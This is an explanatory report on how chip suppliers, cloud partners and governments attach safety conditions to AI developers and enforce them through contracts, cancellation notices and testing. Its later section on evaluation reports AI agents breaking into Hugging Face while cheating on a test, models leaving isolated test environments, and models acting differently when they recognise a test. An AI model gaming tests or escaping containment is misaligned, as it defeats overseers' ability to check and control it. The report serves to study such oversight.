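# Safety conditions set by partners, suppliers and governments on AI developers: how they are enforced and what refusal costs

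## Who can set conditions on an AI developer, and what they can withhold

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, needs a lot of processing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Its developer also needs paying customers, cloud companies that resell the model, and governments that allow its sale. Whoever controls one of these things can ask for something in return, and some of these requests concern safety. For example, a government may want a model off the market until its developer fixes a flaw, or a military customer may want the developer to lift a ban on certain uses.

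In this report, a *condition* is something a developer or a state must do, or not do, to obtain or keep a supply, a contract, a licence or access to a market. The *enforcer* is the supplier, partner or government that sets the condition and acts when the other party fails to meet it. A *lever* is what the enforcer can withhold. *Refusal* means openly declining a condition, while *breach* means accepting it and then breaking it. The enforcer learns of a refusal at once because the developer announces it, but someone has to detect a breach.

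### What a developer needs

| What the developer needs | Who controls it | What they can withhold | How fast it bites | How easily the developer replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip designers and TSMC, the main manufacturer; the US Commerce Department, through export licences | New chips, and permission to ship them | A rule can take effect on publication, though installed chips keep running | With difficulty: several designs exist, but few factories |
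| Data centres | Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft; SpaceX | Compute | Months where the supplier can cancel on notice; otherwise only after a serious breach | Slowly, because spare capacity is scarce |
| Cloud distribution | The same large cloud companies | Good prices, placement and integration for the developer's models | Gradually, as customers drift to other models | Partly, through direct sales |
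| Another firm's model, for companies that build on one | The model's developer, and any government able to order it off | Access to the model | Within hours | Slowly, because products depend on one model's behaviour |
| Government contracts | Defence departments and other agencies | The contract, and contractors' use of the model on the agency's work | Quickly for new work; lawsuits take months | Private customers can replace the money, though not the official approval |
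| The right to sell in a market | Governments and regulators | Permission to sell, or to serve certain customers | Within a day by emergency order; usually longer under a statute | Not at all in that market; the developer can only sell elsewhere |

Anthropic's dependence is the best documented, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It is also more exposed than some rivals. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and owns data centres, so no cloud company has as much leverage over it.

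Taiwan has most of the world's most advanced chip-making capacity, primarily at TSMC. Anthropic told investors that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are still at an early stage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Having several designers helps in a dispute with one of them, but much less if something goes wrong in Taiwan, because a new design still needs a factory. Anthropic also has no spare compute to fall back on, because its customers already want more than it has.

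Contracts matter most for data centres. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on. How quickly a supplier could withdraw them depends on its contract. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 on compute from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer formerly known as xAI. After fixed periods end in January and March 2027, either side may cancel on 90 days' written notice, so the first supply could stop at the end of April. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless a party commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). If that limit binds the suppliers as tightly as it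 binds Anthropic, a cloud company would have little leverage to demand a new safety condition mid-contract.

Anthropic can switch suppliers more easily than a small developer because it already buys from several, but Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a working connection. Anthropic warns that its other sites might not cover the loss of a large one. It has begun to lease chips directly and house them in data centres that partners run for it, which should make it less dependent on any one cloud company, though not on the chip suppliers. Withholding capacity would also hurt the supplier. One customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* relays a Bloomberg report, from an unnamed source, that the customer was Anthropic.

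The large cloud companies sell AI developers' models as well as supplying them with computing power. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Mint's *Explained*. All three also sell AI models that compete with Claude. Anthropic warns that they could favour those models in price, placement or access to compute, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this among the main risks in the filing. A cloud company could do this without stating a condition, and the developer would have trouble proving a motive.

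Withholding access works fastest against companies that train no frontier model and build their products on someone else's. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic by letter to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. A customer cannot switch to a rival model overnight. Control Risks, a consultancy, compares the move to changing cloud providers, because the customer has built its instructions, tests and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular job) around the quirks of one model. Control Risks sells resilience advice, so it has an interest in making this sound hard, but its reasons are plausible.

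A government that restricts its use of an AI developer's products can also limit the developer's sales to other customers. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025 was worth $200 million, a small sum beside the company's revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. After a dispute over permitted uses, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency bar a supplier's products from its own contracts and from its contractors' work for it. Defence contractors therefore cannot use Claude on Pentagon work either (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that other customers may delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

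Permission to sell is the only item on the list that a developer cannot get from someone else. Under EU law, the European Union's AI Office may demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. The United States and China could each close part of the market. In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) highlights passages where Anthropic warns that the US government might bar it from serving customers with links to China, and that the Chinese government might limit access to American models.

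### Orders, contract terms and promises

A safety condition can be backed by a legal order, a contract term, or a voluntary promise with an unstated threat behind it. How the developer can get out of the condition depends on which of these backs it.

A legal order binds a developer even without its consent. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for the June letter but obeyed it. A developer can negotiate or go to court, but it usually has to comply in the meantime, and if it refuses, it risks penalties on top of the original loss.

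A contract term binds a developer because the developer signed it, and only to what the term says. Owning shares in the developer is no substitute for such a term. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, but its shares carry no votes and it has no seat on the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting Class N shares as "primarily strategic business partners". Amazon does, however, supply and finance Anthropic on agreed terms. It has promised up to $15 billion in financing, which it pays out $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. These targets are unrelated to safety, but a lender could tie an instalment to a safety test in the same way.

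The consequences of refusing a voluntary arrangement are harder to identify. In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order under which developers would let the US government see certain models before any other partner. Participation is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, takes the letter as a reminder that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded", and argues that a company the government has just designated a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse. A developer that declines breaks no law, but it could still face consequences that nobody had mentioned, and there may be no decision it can challenge.

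Anthropic's prospectus lists several possible consequences: investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect its staff (Newsbeast, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico). The company also warns of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the list is weak evidence that any official made such a threat. It is better evidence that a developer considers this possibility when deciding what to agree to.

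In May 2026 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI engaged in actions that harm humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release contained no such clause. Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, observed that Musk himself would presumably decide what counts as harm. The missing clause matters less once the fixed periods are over, because SpaceX can then leave on 90 days' notice without proving a breach. Musk can therefore enforce this condition, or a new one, by threatening to give notice. He has also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, but that promise is informal too.

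A government can also rely on a supplier's power to withhold service instead of its own powers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposed that companies renting out compute should keep records of large customers, verify what they are doing, and restrict service to those that break the rules. Similarly, airlines already check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks block suspicious payments. The US executive order that the paper used as a case study is no longer in force, but part of the idea has since become law for a different purpose. Under a US rule of November 2026, data-centre operators abroad must check who ultimately owns their customers, and need a licence to supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they may not buy, and does not test whether models are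 safe.

### More safeguards or fewer

It would be easy to assume that a safety condition always asks for more safety. The Pentagon's demand of Anthropic went the other way.

Within five months, the US government pressed Anthropic first to loosen restrictions on its models and then to tighten them. Both times it cited national security and cut off somebody's access to Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that President Trump said in February that he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. In the June letter, officials sought tighter restrictions because they were worried about a reported jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past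 its safeguards, and wanted the models out of foreign hands.

A cancellation clause, a procurement ban or an export licence works just as well for an enforcer that wants a safeguard removed as for one that wants a safeguard added. Anyone who designs a new lever for safety should expect it to pass at some point to someone with different ideas about what safety requires. The phrase "harm humanity" in Musk's condition is open enough that it could support a demand for tighter limits or for looser ones. It might be read to cover a biased chatbot, or a refusal to help an army. In February, three months before the compute deal, Musk had publicly called Claude biased against several groups of people and told Anthropic to fix it.

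### States as targets

States can also have conditions set on them, because few make their own advanced chips or train their own frontier models. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, over concern that chips will leak from those countries to China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or see companies added to the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American technology, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. These conditions require more safeguards, in the sense of tighter control over who gets the compute.

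Chips are seldom the only thing at stake between two governments. A state may also rely on the same ally for weapons, intelligence or a promise of defence. A dispute over data centres can then put that protection in doubt, even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. An ally could also use this dependence to push for fewer safeguards, for instance by pressing a government to soften its AI law.

States find it even harder than developers to replace what is withheld from them. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, users in allied countries lost access overnight along with everyone else. RUSI expects episodes like this to push governments towards AI of their own, citing European plans for domestic infrastructure and Singapore's national programme, which builds on the openly available Chinese model Qwen. But infrastructure takes years to build, and governments that adopt a Chinese model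 may become dependent on that instead.

### When a party refuses

A company or a state refuses a condition when it expects to lose more by complying than by refusing. Both kinds of loss include things other than money. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have meant that Anthropic gave up limits it had defended in public. A state may see accepting inspections as a loss of sovereignty.

The party has to predict how large the loss would be and whether the enforcer would really impose it, since the enforcer may lose a customer, a tool or an ally by doing so. The party can be wrong about either. Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February and obeyed the Commerce Department in June of the same year, under the same management. It could keep most of its business while it fought the Pentagon, but refusing the Commerce Department would have meant defying a legal order. Obeying meant switching off two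 models, possibly for a few weeks.

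## Writing a condition into a supply contract, and ending supply when it is broken

To cut off a customer over safety without breaking its own contract, a supplier needs a right to do so. A safety clause gives it that right after a particular event, and a cancellation clause lets it end the contract for any reason by giving notice. The choice matters equally to a company renting chips to an AI developer and to an AI developer selling its models to a software company or an army.

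### The parts of a clause

The parties first have to agree on what the customer must or must not do. This should be something that the customer controls and an outsider can observe, such as keeping the filter for questions about biological weapons switched on. "Use AI responsibly" meets neither requirement.

The contract also needs a test that shows whether the customer has kept to the clause. SpaceX's contract with Google covers chip delivery, not safety, but it is a good model because its test is a count and a date, which leave little to dispute. SpaceX promised to make about 110,000 Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs, the usual chips for AI) available by 30 September 2026. If it missed that number, Google had to wait one month, and could then end the contract at once or keep the smaller number of chips for a lower fee, according to Verdict's *SpaceX signs $920m monthly cloud deal with Google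 ahead of IPO* (2026). Safety tests are rarely this clear, but a drafter can come close by requiring that a filter be switched on and that it reach a set score on an agreed set of prompts.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as evidence of a breach. A company that rents out chips can see how much electricity and network capacity its customer uses, but usually not what the customer's models are doing. The clause therefore has to require the customer to provide evidence such as logs, incident reports or an auditor's findings.

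Someone must then decide whether the evidence meets the contract's test for a breach. A supplier that decides for itself can act within hours, but the customer will suspect its motives. A court is more trustworthy but may take a year. A reasonable compromise is an arbitrator or technical evaluator whom both sides chose in advance, especially if the supplier may suspend supply in an emergency and the arbitrator or evaluator reviews that decision within days.

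The notice a customer gets, and the time it has to fix the problem, should depend on the danger. Thirty days is reasonable for a late report but far too long when a model is breaking into hospitals' computer systems. Customers on standard terms may get very little notice even when nobody alleges danger. Willison (2026) reports in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that in May 2026 xAI gave users two weeks' warning before it retired Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models. One user had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast.

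The response to a breach should escalate from a warning to reduced supply, then suspension and finally termination. A supplier whose only remedy is termination will hesitate to use it over a small breach, and the customer knows this. To reduce supply, a company that sells access to models can withhold the newest one. A data-centre owner can switch off some of the chips, but the developer then chooses which work to stop, and may well stop the least profitable work instead of the most dangerous.

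Finally, the contract should state what a suspended customer has to show to regain supply, and how soon the supplier must then restore it. Otherwise the customer may look for another supplier instead of fixing the problem. In a shortage, the supplier may also have rented the chips to someone else by the time the customer has fixed it.

### What SpaceX and Anthropic agreed

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Both companies had pressing reasons to sign. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in revenue and usage in a year, but in the first quarter both grew at an annualised rate of 80 times. SpaceX had more chips than the users of its own chatbot, Grok, needed, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

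Public accounts of the lease's length seem to conflict. SpaceX disclosed on 20 May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either company could leave on 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Eight days later Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years. He described a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice for mutual cancellation "thereafter", and said SpaceX had asked for the short term (quoted in NDTV, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date*, 2026). SpaceX then amended its prospectus to say that the right to give notice began after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

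IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles the accounts by adding three months to 90 days, which makes about 180 days. This works if Musk's 180 days already include the notice period, though his "thereafter" suggests they don't. Either way, the lease was due to end in May 2029 unless someone cancelled it first.

The terms have since changed. Under the agreements Anthropic disclosed in October, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the earliest date for notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027.

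Nobody has found Musk's "harm humanity" condition in a contract or a filing. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that it was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause. Both companies later filed descriptions of the deal, which cover price, length and cancellation but do not mention harm. The condition could still be in the agreements themselves, which are not public. In May, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, so it had no duty to publish them.

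Even if the words are in the contract, SpaceX would struggle to apply them. Anthropic has told investors that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. A few of the attempts succeeded, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic's AI helped to harm several organisations, but outsiders had manipulated it into doing so, and Anthropic detected the operation. A supplier that wanted its chips back could argue that this counted as harming humanity, Anthropic could argue that it did not, and nothing in Musk's sentence would settle the dispute.

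### Why notice can be the stronger lever

If SpaceX invoked the harm condition, Anthropic could sue for damages and ask a court to make SpaceX keep the chips running in the meantime. SpaceX would have to prove that the condition was part of the contract and that Anthropic's AI had harmed humanity in the sense both companies intended. Cancelling on notice is easier, because SpaceX only has to show that the fixed period is over and that it sent a letter.

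SpaceX made much the same point to the SEC staff. It said that either party could cancel "without adverse contractual consequences", and claimed that it could easily move the capacity to other customers because frontier AI compute was so scarce. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX's case for not publishing the agreements depended on this right to cancel, so it had a reason to stress how easily it could part with Anthropic. Still, if the shortage is real, a threat to cancel is believable. The threat also works for small demands, such as adding or dropping a single safeguard.

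SpaceX has used the same kind of termination clause with other AI companies. Its contract with Google allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. Its contract with Reflection AI, a start-up that develops openly available models, has the same notice period after the first three months, according to CNA's *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026).

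Notice has serious weaknesses as a safety tool. It cannot quickly stop a model that is already doing damage, because the supplier has to keep the chips running for another 90 days. The customer can also spend those 90 days moving its work. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Because a supplier does not have to give a reason, the customer may not learn what it should fix. Musk has already mentioned a reason unrelated to safety: SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight".

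The supplier also cannot threaten to cancel during a fixed period. When SpaceX agreed to the later dates, it gave up that threat for several months and got a much larger contract. A supplier that cares about safety should ask for a proper safety clause before it agrees to a fixed period, while the customer still needs its agreement.

### A version of Musk's clause that could be applied

The table shows Musk's condition rewritten as a demand for more safeguards. It covers one danger, a model that breaks into other people's computers. The numbers are illustrative, and real parties would negotiate them.

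| Part | Musk's public statement | A version that could be applied |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Anthropic's AI must not engage in "actions that harm humanity" | After a break-in by one of its models, Anthropic must stop running that model on the leased chips until it has fixed the cause |
| Test | None | A model on the leased chips entered an outside organisation's computers without permission, and either acted on its own or got past a safeguard listed in the contract |
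| Evidence | None; Musk referred to his own meetings with Anthropic's staff | Anthropic's incident report, due within three days, and its logs. A press report can start an inquiry but cannot prove a break-in |
| Who decides | Not stated | An outside evaluator whom both companies name when they sign, within ten days |
| Notice and repair | None | 30 days from the evaluator's finding, or none if the break-ins are continuing |
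| Steps | SpaceX reclaims the compute | A written warning with the finding; a quarter of the chips off after 30 days; all of them off after 60; termination after 90. SpaceX may switch everything off at once if break-ins are continuing, subject to the evaluator's review within two days |
| Route back | None | SpaceX restores supply within five days after the evaluator confirms the repair. Until termination it may not rent out the suspended chips or use them itself |

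Under this version, the September 2025 hacking would have been a breach if Claude ran on the leased chips, the hackers got past a listed safeguard, and Anthropic kept the model running without a fix. An evaluator could check each condition from records. Anthropic would also know that it had to fix the safeguard and prove it was fixed.

The parties would still have to settle how much Anthropic pays during a suspension. If Anthropic pays the full fee for chips it cannot use, SpaceX has no reason to restore supply quickly. If it pays nothing, SpaceX loses billions of dollars because of somebody else's breach, and may decide never to enforce the clause. Having Anthropic pay half the fee might be about right.

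A narrow clause like this will miss dangers that nobody thought of when signing. The right to cancel on notice is a reasonable fallback for those. The supplier can use the clause to end supply within days in a foreseeable emergency, and can cancel on notice if a problem develops over months.

### How OpenAI gave Cursor notice and then stayed

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the start-up that makes it for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August (Shah and Kalia, 2026). On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the supply contract, and proposed 12 November as the shut-off date.

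OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would use its technology within its terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both businesses now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also wrote that it had a "new level of accountability" for the use of Astra, its next model. This counts as a demand for more safeguards because OpenAI was asking for tighter control over how a customer used its models.

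OpenAI relied on a change-of-control clause, which allows one party to leave the contract if somebody buys the other. It did not accuse Cursor itself of a breach, and under this clause it did not have to prove one. But OpenAI had only a limited time after the purchase to use the clause, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved. This may be why it gave notice first and negotiated afterwards. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, had indicated by 1 September that talks were under way.

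The notice ran for 76 days, which OpenAI described as the longest its contract provided for. During that time it kept supplying its existing models but withheld new ones, including Astra. Reducing supply this way was sensible because it gave developers who relied on the tool time to adjust, while SpaceX still faced the prospect of selling a programming tool without OpenAI's best model.

SpaceX still had some protection against the cut-off. Developers could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Anthropic announced that it would add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. But Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect only customers who choose to leave, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).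 A company in Cursor's position has to negotiate protection against being cut off before it signs.

OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI also announced improvements to its own safeguards.

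The threat probably got OpenAI better terms, since SpaceX would otherwise have had little reason to reopen the contract. Neither company has published the new protections, so outsiders can't judge how much the terms improved. Money may also have mattered. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted revenue before going public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep popular models in a product that had cost it $60 billion and perhaps to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

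OpenAI could have handled the extension better. A customer given an open-ended extension can tell that the supplier does not want to carry out its threat. A supplier that needs more time to negotiate should set a new deadline and list what the two sides still have to agree on.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A supplier can also set conditions on who its customers are. Anthropic already declined to sell in China, but foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could still buy Claude. In September 2025 it tightened access by barring any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where Anthropic does not sell, regardless of where the customer operates. Anthropic argued that such owners could be forced to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance their own AI models or help a foreign military.

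Ownership is easy to test because nobody has to prove that a customer misused Claude or intended to. It is normally listed in company records, though Anthropic needs know-your-customer checks to get at them. But such a simple rule can exclude companies that pose little risk and miss companies under strong Chinese influence. A Singapore games studio with a Chinese parent loses access even if it only used Claude to fix bugs, while a company with a 45% Chinese shareholder falls below the threshold even if that shareholder has more influence than any other.

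The later parts of a clause, such as warnings and time to improve, hardly apply here, because a barred customer has no fault to repair and can return only if its owners change. It would still benefit from a reasonable period to move its work elsewhere. Anthropic also has trouble applying the rule evenly because it sells both directly and through other companies, and it tells investors that customer verification varies by channel.

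### How Microsoft cut off part of an army

In August 2025 the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had disabled certain cloud-storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. In this case the supplier was demanding more safeguards from a state customer.

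The case went reasonably well by the standards listed above. Microsoft's terms banned a recognisable kind of conduct, though what counts as "mass" is open to argument. Microsoft relied on its own business records, including accounts and internal messages, and did not read the customer's files. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled particular services and continued others, including cybersecurity work for Israel. A supplier will find it much harder to act if it can only cut off a whole country.

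Microsoft failed to detect the breach itself. An earlier review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and that changed only after journalists with inside sources investigated. The remedy was also limited, because Microsoft could end its own involvement but not the surveillance while another supplier was willing to take the work. The *Guardian* reported that the unit moved the data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. A supplier in this position might do better to preserve evidence and restrict data exports as soon as it opens a review, if its contract allows that.

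### Can a rival use safety as a pretext?

Many of these suppliers compete with their customers, and may be tempted to cut off a rival and give safety as the reason. OpenAI sells Codex, a programming tool that competes with Cursor. In July, a month before the notice, Cursor and SpaceX's AI business had released a model together, Grok 4.5. IDC concluded that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. SpaceX's Grok competes with Claude, and SpaceX could use the reclaimed chips for it. Anthropic's ownership rule hurts Chinese companies that build competing models. Microsoft had no obvious rivalry with Unit 8200, but it faced protests from its own staff, so it had both safety and reputational reasons to end supply.

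OpenAI's motives in the Cursor case were probably mixed, and outsiders have no good way to separate caution from commercial interest. The past violations OpenAI cited were specific, and Musk had admitted one of them in court. OpenAI also gave as much notice as its contract provided for, which would be odd if it wanted to sabotage a competitor. But it did not allege that Cursor had done anything wrong, and its best model became available again once the two companies had signed a deal whose safeguards outsiders cannot inspect.

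A good clause makes the supplier's motive matter less. If an outside evaluator has to find that a break-in took place, a supplier cannot invoke the clause against a rival without one. The ban on reusing suspended chips removes much of the profit the supplier could make from a false alarm. The supplier should also have to put the same clause in its contracts with other customers and report each use, so that people can see whether it suspends only its competitors.

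A vague safety clause matters less when the supplier can end the contract without a pretext, as SpaceX will be able to do once the fixed periods end. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, so a vague clause in them would give a competitor a way out that it does not currently have. Anthropic should resist loose wording most in those contracts.

Contract wording cannot stop a supplier that competes with its customer from declining to renew, or from releasing its best model in its own products first. The customer can protect itself only by keeping a second supplier ready, as Cursor did with Claude.

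## Checking whether a developer meets the condition

A developer can break a safety condition without anyone outside noticing. If it switches off a filter for one large customer, or keeps using a model that has broken into someone's computers, the enforcer will learn of it only from people who can see part of the developer's work. They may be government testers, evaluators inside the company, auditors, business partners, or the cloud company that supplies the compute.

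### Government tests before release

The US Commerce Department tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work in Britain. Developers give both bodies access voluntarily, and OpenAI was among the first to sign up, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

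Testers may run a model with its safeguards on, to see whether they hold, or off, to see what the model could do if they failed. OpenAI later described a test of its models' hacking skill in which UK AISI disabled the filters. An enforcer needs both results, because a weak safeguard matters little if the model can't do much damage.

According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the two bodies' tests of its models' capabilities and of its safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements. OpenAI has a reason to speak well of a voluntary scheme, but it also admits that outsiders found things to fix.

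If a condition requires a set score on an agreed list of prompts, the developer can train its model on the list. CAISI and Scale AI have built a test that avoids this, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale keeps them away from the models. When Scale tested about 30 frontier models, they often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. To prevent developers from training on the test, a contract should name the subject and the pass mark but leave the questions to the tester.

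CAISI is a weak basis for anyone else's condition, however. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). It has also stopped publishing its findings, so a cloud company or a foreign government cannot act on them. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, which would make findings that suit the president harder to trust. The White House's framework for testing models' hacking ability, finalised in August, is also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

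Tests just before release also come too late for some problems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this claim because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing supports it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

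Testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. OpenAI's models, with their safeguards reduced, reached the public internet during hacking tests by outside evaluators. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, but Irregular, a private testing company, had meant to keep its tests isolated. A clause that requires such tests should also specify who is responsible if a model escapes the test environment.

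### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer and can follow a model through training and internal use. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the pledge by giving evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic started first. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It was also working with SecureBio, another nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture.

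METR had already been working inside Anthropic since August on an earlier project, which gives the best idea so far of what such access adds. The team saw data on training and compute, saw results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 the company had published with an earlier model, and the difference came from models that nobody outside could test.

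METR also checked Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that AI will automate AI research, for which the company has an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

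A finding that a crossing is "plausible" is hard to enforce. If a supply contract had depended on that threshold, Anthropic would have said that METR had not found a breach, and the supplier would have said that METR had not ruled one out. The parties have to settle in advance whether a plausible crossing counts as a breach. For a dangerous threshold, it makes sense to count it as one until the developer shows otherwise.

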